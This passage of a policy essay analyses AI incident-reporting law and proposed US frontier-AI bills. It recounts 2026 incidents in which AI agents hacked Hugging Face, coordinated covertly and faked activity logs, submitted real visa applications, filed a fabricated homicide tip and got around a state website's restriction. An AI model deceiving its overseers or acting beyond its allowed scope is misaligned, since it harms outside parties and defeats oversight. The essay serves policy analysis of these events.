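| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | A cyberattack by AI agents, but nothing close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injuries | No |
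| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Agents faked parts of their own activity logs during a test of hacking ability | Arguably |

The law's fourth category of incident doesn't require anyone to be hurt, and its exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exception does not obviously apply to the faked logs. KQED oversimplifies the law by describing it as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

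It is harder to judge whether the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Falsifying records while attacking an outside company seems like fairly good evidence that it did, though officials could reasonably disagree. Snow may not have known about the faked logs, because the independent report that described them came out about two weeks after the hearing. An awkward feature of SB 53 is that the company has most of the facts that determine whether an incident is reportable, and officials may not see them unless the company reports the incident.

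A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a weak explanation here, because the developer's own models were the attackers. It would be sensible if criminals had broken into the developer's payroll system.

The gap was partly deliberate. Lawmakers limited a duty to report hacking to cases where physical harm occurred while SB 53 was in the legislature, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. New York's bill at that time required reports even when serious harm was only possible, but the final RAISE Act adopted California's definitions, as did the Illinois law. If the same attack happened in 2027, the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would make no difference unless officials there read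 the fourth category more broadly than California officials did.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right, because the bill covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if that harm had not occurred. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

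OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal would cover the Hugging Face attack. In the wording Engadget quotes, OpenAI asks for monitoring and better security, but not for a requirement that developers tell the state what they find.

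### What the EU learned

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An accompanying voluntary code of practice sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. California, where OpenAI is based, did not require such a notice.

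The notice does not appear to have led to any public findings. According to GovAI, the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. A notification still lets a regulator ask questions while the evidence is fresh, but OpenAI had already publicly disclosed the attack, so this notice probably added little unless it contained details that the company had kept out of its public statements.

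### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI allowed two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the attack. In late August they reported that about 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could communicate without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked, whereas OpenAI had first said that its models expected Hugging Face to hold the answers. This finding is useful to other developers because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the cause.

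But OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, Mission Local reports. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it investigated and fixed the problem.

Those dates exclude the irregular activity in May and everything OpenAI did after the attack ended. The report could therefore describe the agents' behaviour in detail, but it couldn't establish whether OpenAI's staff had missed or ignored a warning. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, praised the researchers' work but said it hardly dealt with OpenAI's organisational failures. He called "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it" an open question.

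A company under investigation should not decide which of its failures are relevant, though OpenAI had some good reasons to set limits. A narrow technical inquiry is quicker than one that also judges the conduct of managers, and other companies needed the technical lessons soon. OpenAI could also have refused to let anyone in. No federal body has the role for AI that the National Transportation Safety Board has for airliner crashes in the United States. The Board chooses what to examine, and the airline can't exclude its own maintenance department.

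### Anthropic's incidents

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to review transcripts of its own cyber evaluations. It stopped the evaluations that day, and by the next day it had identified three cases in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July. No regulator had asked about the incidents, and the timing suggests that OpenAI's public disclosure prompted the review.

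Members of Congress asked questions afterwards, with limited success. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that Anthropic's first response did not address whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the tests before 23 July. Democrats were in the minority and could not compel an answer.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some involved the websites of federal, state and local agencies. The company wrote that the incidents it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than those it reported in July and September.

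*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) describes a model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department did not process any of them because they were incomplete, and said the model had not compromised its systems.

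In another incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It submitted a tip from an invented witness who recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid all forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

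| Incident | When it happened | When the company found out | When the affected party learned of the company's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October |

Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false homicide tip "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police, for a full delay of 81 days.

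Stricter reporting deadlines would have affected only the nine days between the tip and Anthropic's notice. If the tip had counted as a critical safety incident, SB 53 would have given Anthropic until 13 October, so its notice would have come before the deadline. The 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois would have expired on 1 October. These deadlines do not start until a company learns what its model has done. OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty would help with this, because a company that checks its logs every day can report within days of an incident, rather than within days of eventually noticing it.

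Long delays in disclosing incidents were common in 2026. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach there, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. It also counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which involved an outside party.

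### Does any law back the federal "must"?

The Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's report the same day. Its leaders said that AI companies have a critical national security duty to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to act quickly to repair any harm. They demanded that Anthropic be fully transparent with the public, compensate those affected and cooperate with law enforcement. In a passage that Stan quotes, they also warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

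No statute appears to support this demand. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* notes, citing Axios, that the statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty. The statement also did not define "incident" and set no deadline beyond "immediately", so a company could not easily tell whether it had complied. Officials might have tried to demand information under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the basis for Biden's reporting duty, but the Force does not appear to have invoked it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that officials said they were "now requiring" notification, which overstates their legal position.

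A developer might comply even if the White House cannot fine it. When the Force issued its statement, Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in court and preparing to go public, so it had good reason not to anger the White House.

The Force's demand for openness with the public did not bring prompt disclosure of an incident in Georgia. Claude had worked around a restriction on a state website to collect vote totals for a statistics project, and Anthropic told the White House and Georgia's secretary of state in early October. The public learned of it about three weeks later, when Anthropic confirmed it to Axios, according to The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data*. For about two weeks after the Force made its demand, the company, the state and the White House all knew about the incident and none of them had announced it. A source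 told Axios that federal officials had unsuccessfully urged Georgia to disclose it. Anthropic said Claude had not obtained individual voters' records or changed any votes, so the harm was small.

On 15 October the Force assigned Emil Michael to build its reporting system for breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A standard process would help with practical matters, such as whom a company should contact at midnight on a Saturday, but it would not make reporting compulsory. The government does not appear to have published the process by early December.

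### What counts as a control incident?

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating AI agents. The practices include definitions that fit the events of 2026 much better than SB 53's do. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the three main terms:

- A **control incident** occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these to define the agents' task or to ensure human oversight.
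- An action is **uninstructed** if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it.
- A **near-miss** is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while a control incident originates with the AI system and counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The attack on Hugging Face was both. OpenAI had instructed its agents to hack in a test, but not to attack another company.

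The visa applications also seem to qualify, because the model left its practice environment and used a real government service. The police tip is less clear. Anthropic had not banned form submissions, but its instructions surely contained an implicit rule against lying to the police, so the case depends mainly on whether one tip that ended up in spam was "significant". A similar tip that a monitor blocked just before an agent submitted it would probably be a near-miss.

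The definition excludes attacks in which an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions. The exclusion helps investigators find the cause, since a manipulated agent needs different safeguards from one that exceeds its task unprompted, but it makes no difference to a company whose systems the agent has damaged. Another objection, in TechRadar's opinion piece, is that the practices are written for organisations that train or test agents, and none of the organisations affected in 2026 was doing either at the time. Mitiga has an interest in this argument because it sells security services to potential victims, but the practices do have this gap.

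Under the practices, developers should shut down the agents when an incident occurs and preserve enough evidence to reconstruct what happened. They should then share information about incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA and, where appropriate, give the public details "as early as feasible," according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. If OpenAI had followed such practices in the spring, officials might have heard about the irregular activity in May, two months before the attack, but reporting it would have been voluntary, as it still is.

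NIST plans further guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency may divide its main incident-response manual into two parts, one on cyberattacks involving AI and one on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

### How GovAI would close the gaps

According to GovAI's brief, published a month before the federal practices, people learned about recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by developers, breached companies and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already required reporting, so the brief concludes that their rules have important gaps.

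It recommends that mandatory reporting cover near-misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. These two changes would do the most to fix SB 53. Three of the law's four incident categories apply only after someone has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has caused harm, and the fourth covers only deception that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Airlines and regulators study close calls because they happen far more often than crashes and can reveal the same weaknesses. The main objection is that a broad definition could send a small state office more trivial reports than it can handle. An agent may try and fail to open a forbidden file thousands of times a day. A rule could limit reports to "significant" events, as the federal definition of a control incident does, and could also let companies group minor events into a monthly summary.

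GovAI would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses, and specify which data developers must preserve for them. An investigation could fail if a company had deleted the logs needed to reconstruct what hundreds of agents did. The brief also calls for more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to its developer. Hugging Face knew on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but could not publicly say whose agent it was. With better attribution, it could have contacted OpenAI immediately.

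Developers would then have to make plans to fix their failures, and someone would have to follow up and share the lessons across the industry. Anthropic's July review suggests how valuable this could be, since the company found its three incidents within about a day of starting to look.

### Candour and lawsuits

GovAI also proposes piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and honestly. Hoefer explains that companies may need this protection because a plaintiff or prosecutor can use a good incident report to prove that the company was at fault. Such a report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, which other developers can use to prevent the next incident.

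OpenAI's experience will not encourage other companies to be frank. It published a technical report, admitted outside investigators and called the attack a "warning shot". By November, a safety nonprofit and California had each sued it, and California's Attorney General had called the attack "entirely foreseeable", the Los Angeles Times reports. Both might well have sued even if OpenAI had been less open, since Hugging Face had already made the attack public. But a company whose incident is still secret may conclude that it has more to lose by reporting it than by staying silent.

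But legal exposure can also make companies more open. Anthropic confirmed the Georgia incident the day before it announced plans to sell shares, when hiding a serious problem could have led to investor lawsuits. OpenAI's lawyers presumably also knew that Hugging Face might identify the attacker on its own.

A safe harbour that excused the incident would go too far, because a careless company could escape liability by being the first to report. Aviation law has a better model. Courts cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, but injured passengers can still sue and prove their case with other evidence. An AI law could similarly keep a prompt, honest report out of court while leaving the company liable for what its agents did. It could also withdraw the protection from any company that reported late or left out important facts.

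## What would the current bills add?

The main bills in Congress would let developers keep training and releasing models without permission, but would require them to report serious incidents to a federal office and hire outside auditors. Some bills would also let officials stop a dangerous model. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

The most detailed current bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, according to the list of House actions in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, dates the introduction to 21 July. Crowell & Moring give June, which is when the two sponsors released an earlier and much broader draft.

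### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

The US House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version its sponsors published, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts developers above it into three tiers. It counts each developer's revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of its affiliates.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above the threshold | Public report on each new model; incident reports |
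| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

The FRONTIER Act's spending test partly fixes a weakness in California's SB 53, which lets a well-funded start-up with little revenue avoid the heavier duties. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion and earned $60 million in three years would count as large under the Act, but one that had spent the same amount and earned nothing would not, even though a company without customers can still lose control of a model. The laboratory without revenue would still have to report such an incident.

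A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds every two years but could only raise them. If researchers found a way to build an equally dangerous model with half the computation, lowering the threshold would take another Act of Congress.

### Incident reports within 72 hours

A developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

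New York and Illinois have the same 72-hour limit as the FRONTIER Act, but the federal bill defines an incident much more broadly. Under the state laws, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or gets hurt. The FRONTIER Act doesn't have that condition, so it would probably have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which California officials decided OpenAI did not have to report.

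"Probably" is necessary because the bill does not define loss of control. A company could argue that it never lost control of a model that was breaking into somebody's servers, because its engineers could have switched the model off at any moment. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the bill, wants to add language on containment, meaning measures to keep a model inside its test environment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A definition of loss of control would be a useful part of that language.

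The fines would apply to every frontier developer, whereas the state laws fine only large ones. Each day of a continuing violation would carry a separate fine of up to $1 million, so a report that arrived 30 days late could cost $30 million.

### Two kinds of audit

Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The terms are close to those in Illinois, where developers can also stop auditors from taking notes. However, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation, which no state law provides for, so developers would have less freedom to write themselves easy ones.

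Very large developers would also need an independent verification organization, an outside body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer can't negotiate over the wording first.

"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce $20 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance of it contributing to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the verifier thinks the chance is 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. The bill doesn't prescribe this arithmetic, but nobody can yet measure such a probability well enough to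 tell 1% from 3%, which is a problem for any method that weighs probability against magnitude. A popular model can also pass the test while posing more danger than an unpopular one could.

When a verifier finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about it. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that response is adequate, and its opinion reaches the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original report. It is less clear what happens if the developer declines a recommendation. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the bill leaves open whether those rules would bind developers or only verifiers, and its list of punishable violations does not include ignoring a recommendation.

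Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and strongly supports the bill, wants it to give the government more tools for making companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This is the most useful amendment proposed so far, because without it officials could read two years of bad reports about a developer and have no obvious power to act until they could justify an emergency order.

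The bill would give verifiers a good reason not to go easy on the companies that pay them. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. The bill would also make verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, so the threat of losing their licence would have to provide most of their incentive to be strict.

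### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". As in SB 53, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

The definition of "imminent" covers any "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. A Secretary could argue that a model that already gives expert help with biological weapons meets the test, even if no one seems likely to use it that way soon. But a court might well insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent". The sponsors could settle the question by stating how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

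The process starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. If the Secretary served an order on 1 March, the latest dates would be:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The order takes effect |
| 11 March | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
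| 10 April | The Secretary must decide, if the request came on the last day |
| 14 April | Last full day on which a final order can replace the provisional one |
| 13 July | A final order issued on 14 April lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, although the Secretary also picks the hearing officer. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only with a new finding. The Secretary must lift an order once the danger has passed.

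A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Until the final order, courts could hear only constitutional objections, so a developer might wait about six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence against its model.

Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not evade it by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

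Any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. Trahan has called existing federal governance "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). The Commerce Department's restriction on two Anthropic models in June fits that description fairly well. But an official could still avoid the new procedure by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as access by foreign nationals.

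### Trahan's revision

The July bill would limit state regulation, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead set a federal floor, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed.

The change gives up the "single, clear national standard" that Trahan promised developers in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Her revision would set a national minimum, and states could still require more. That makes the bill easier for Democrats to support and harder for Republicans who joined because they wanted uniform rules.

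### The other federal proposals

**The Great American AI Act.** The FRONTIER Act grew out of the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft that also covered subjects such as workforce training and AI literacy. Tech Times reported that the draft would have required OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have licensed the auditors, and a violation would have cost $1 million. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some in the industry objected to an "aggressive auditing regime".

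The sponsors kept the six-month interval in the FRONTIER Act, but only for very large developers, and made the new Under Secretary responsible for the licensing. They also narrowed the limits on state law. The first draft had worried Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Purser called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions". The sponsors split the rest of the draft into separate bills, and the House Science Committee has approved several of them.

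Anthropic has privately given members of Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes duties much like those in the FRONTIER Act: risk tests, published safety plans, incident reports to the Commerce Department and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk they found that is on the bill's list. The draft also protects whistleblowers, which the FRONTIER Act does not.

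The largest difference is in who can suspend a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so a model that helped someone make a nerve agent might not qualify. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

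Baker Botts points out that no recently disclosed incident has caused that much harm, which shows how high the threshold is. Officials might still have been able to use the power, because they would have to prove a risk of such harm, not the harm itself.

**The AI Kill Switch Act** (H.R. 9917) would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have applied to that attack. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test, and at least one of the models was unreleased. Lieu could fix this by amending the bill to cover internal use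 and exclude only tests that stay inside their test environment.

**Senator Cantwell's framework.** Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a policy framework but not a bill. Crowell & Moring report that it would require developers to promptly disclose material incidents to the government, including loss of control over agents, failures of critical safeguards, dangerous cyber capabilities and "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. This list fits the events of 2026 better than California's does. But "promptly" will need to be replaced with a specific deadline, since companies took weeks or months to tell some of the organisations their models had affected.

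**Liability.** Two bills would let victims sue when an AI agent hacks them: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act. Suing is difficult now because the main federal hacking statute generally requires the hacker to have acted intentionally, and a developer whose agent broke into a computer can say that no human intended it. Lawsuits also don't depend on a regulator's staffing or willingness to act. But they compensate people after the damage, and victims must first find out whose agent was responsible.

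### What California's experts recommended

On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom's panel of AI experts recommended going well beyond SB 53. Developers would have to report incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. The state would license auditors and could order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous system. The panel also called for limits on using AI to build more capable AI.

The 48-hour limit would be the easiest to adopt, because California already has an office that receives reports. But it would do little good unless legislators also widened SB 53's definition of an incident.

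The shutdown power is more ambitious. A developer could move its computers to another state, so an order might have to forbid it from offering the model to Californians. That would still be a serious threat to a company with customers and staff in California. An order would be much harder to enforce against a model used only internally, in a data centre in Texas, but the limits on AI building AI would matter most for such models.

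Newsom leaves office in early January 2027, so any bill would need his successor's signature. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in Congress, so California's legislators will have to find another sponsor. Wiener wants to introduce federal safety standards with independent verification.

### One incident under each proposal

Rowan, an invented company, belongs to the FRONTIER Act's highest tier. At noon on Monday 7 June 2027, its engineers discover that an unreleased model, which they use to write software, has been logging in to other companies' servers. Nobody has been hurt, and the model has not tried to deceive Rowan. If each proposal were already in force, Rowan's duties would look roughly like this:

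| Proposal | What Rowan must do | By when | Who could order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Report a loss of control to the Under Secretary | Noon on 10 June | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | Report to Commerce, if this is a major safety incident | No public deadline | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably nothing, because outsiders can't use the model | None | Probably nobody |
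| Cantwell's framework | Report a loss of control over an agent | "Promptly" | Nobody named |
| Liability bills | Make no report, but face possible lawsuits | None | Nobody named |
| California panel | Report to the state | Noon on 9 June | State officials |

If Rowan sold the same system to customers and earned enough from it, the AI Kill Switch Act would probably apply too. Rowan would then have until 22 June to report, and Homeland Security could order a shutdown.

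Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could also demand a special assessment from Rowan's verifier. If the verifier decided that its last favourable report no longer held, it would have seven days to explain why, and Rowan would have another seven to respond. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could not order a stop just because the model had broken into a computer system. Breaking into a few office servers would be unlikely to cause anything close to $1 billion in damage, though access to a power grid's controls might be enough. In most incidents like those of 2026, the emergency power would therefore go unused, and the law's main effect would come from the reports it requires.

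Under the FRONTIER Act, Rowan would have to tell the government about the break-ins, but no clause requires it to tell the companies whose servers the model entered. Those companies need the warning most, since they may have passwords to change. Adding one sentence that requires notice to known victims within the same 72 hours would fix this.

### What is new since 2023, and what would come back

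Biden's 2023 order required developers to report their training plans, their security and the results of any red-team tests. The FRONTIER Act would restore some of that reporting. A developer that redacted a published document would have to send the Under Secretary the full version, including details of how it protects its model weights. Large developers would also send regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

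The 2023 duty also applied to companies that only intended to train a large model and to owners of large computing clusters. The FRONTIER Act would not restore these parts. It applies only once training has begun, so officials could learn of a newcomer's first frontier model later than under Biden's order. This is a mistake, because advance notice takes developers little effort and gives the government time to prepare.

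The deadlines for reporting incidents, the compulsory audits and the emergency order would all be new at the federal level. The penalties would also be larger than under the 2023 arrangement, which capped the fine for ignoring a demand at $10,000. Because Congress would have created the duties, a new president could not cancel them on the first day in office.

### Could officials handle these powers?

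One objection is that the government lacks the people to do this work. The FRONTIER Act would give an office that doesn't exist yet 180 days to write three sets of rules. Developers' fees would pay only for the registration system, so Congress would have to fund everything else. The biggest developers would have to hire a verifier starting one year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take a client. If officials spent six months writing rules and six more licensing a verifier, that requirement would not take effect until two years after the law passed.

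Representative Josh Gottheimer doubts that outside testers could replace the government, arguing in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that they lack the capacity and the security clearances. He has proposed mandatory reviews by the National Security Agency before release. Fathom, by contrast, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods faster than a legislature or a single agency could. Both may be right about different dangers. A private firm can check whether a company monitors its AI agents, but it may never see the classified information needed to assess a cyberweapon.

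Neither argument is a reason to delay incident reports, which need a secure inbox and a modest number of people who understand them. Congress could start with the reports and add the audits as verifiers become available.

The fear that officials would misuse a shutdown power is harder to answer. The president can fire the Secretary of Commerce at will, and in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two restrictions on its models. A Secretary who wanted to punish a developer could issue a provisional order without notice just before a major launch. Being offline for six weeks might cost the company billions, even if the order then lapsed.

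As safeguards, the bill would give Congress a copy of every order within three days and prevent the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts. Developers might also be safer than they are today, when officials can improvise with export controls. Still, the bar on early court review is unnecessary. Anthropic's requirement of a judge's approval prevents more abuse, but it could delay action by hours if a model were spreading between data centres. It would be better to let the Secretary stop a model at once and require a judge to confirm the order within, say, five days. Courts already work quickly in other emergencies, where a temporary restraining order issued without notice normally expires after 14 days.

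Critics can also object that the companies are writing their own rules. Anthropic has drafted a bill, OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53, and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the White House Accord. A company has reason to prefer duties it already meets and a high bar for shutdowns. It may also prefer rules that cost smaller rivals more, although the main bills exempt small developers from the expensive parts.

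But legislators need technical help, and a proposal isn't wrong just because a company made it. Anthropic's whistleblower clause would expose Anthropic as well as its competitors. It makes sense to examine each clause for what its author gains. The ban on action by any other agency deserves the most suspicion, because Anthropic spent much of 2026 in court against one of those agencies. Companies would also have less influence over the details under the FRONTIER Act, since the Under Secretary would have to publish draft rules and take comments from anyone.

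### Could any of this become law?

Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. The House does not appear to have voted by early December. Lieu also wants to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends.

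The bills will start again in a friendlier Congress. Democrats will control both chambers, and Lieu will hold the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But much of that concern was about data centres, so the result is a weak mandate for audits of model developers.

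The majority may not choose Trahan's bill. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably build on the party's own framework instead of her deal with Obernolte. Lieu is already drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would let states go further. Trahan's November revision looks like an attempt to keep her bill under consideration.

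In the Senate, Democrats need at least four Republicans to end debate. That is possible, since Hawley has co-sponsored a liability bill, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz among the senators reviving an earlier AI safety bill. A budget bill would avoid that requirement, but it could not include most safety duties because Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental.

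The president's veto is a bigger obstacle. If every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. Trump dismissed AI leaders' calls for regulation in September, and the Under Secretary's office might look like the kind of new rule-making body that his advisers oppose. He is also unlikely to welcome a clause that limits his power to restrict a model.

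The president might accept a smaller measure. His Super Intelligence Force already insists that developers report incidents immediately, though no statute backs the demand, and its charter reportedly raises the question of a legal duty to report. A short bill requiring incident reports would give the administration a power it already claims, and Congress could attach it to the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto. The audits and the emergency order will probably have to wait for a different president, or for an incident serious enough to change this one's mind.

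State legislatures can copy the FRONTIER Act's broader definition of an incident into their own laws next year, whether or not the bill becomes federal law. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November and will hold 30 governorships.

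## Should developers need permission to train or release a model?

Frontier developers should probably need a licence to operate, because a licence could prevent a catastrophe that no later penalty could repair. The case for requiring approval of every model is weaker. Evaluators can't yet show that a model is safe, although they can often show that one is dangerous, so an official who approved a release would be guessing about much of the risk.

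### From Altman's testimony to a Senate bill

Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that didn't meet its safety standards. He did not want the rules to burden small start-ups or open-source projects. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, also favoured a new agency, while IBM's Christina Montgomery urged the senators to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

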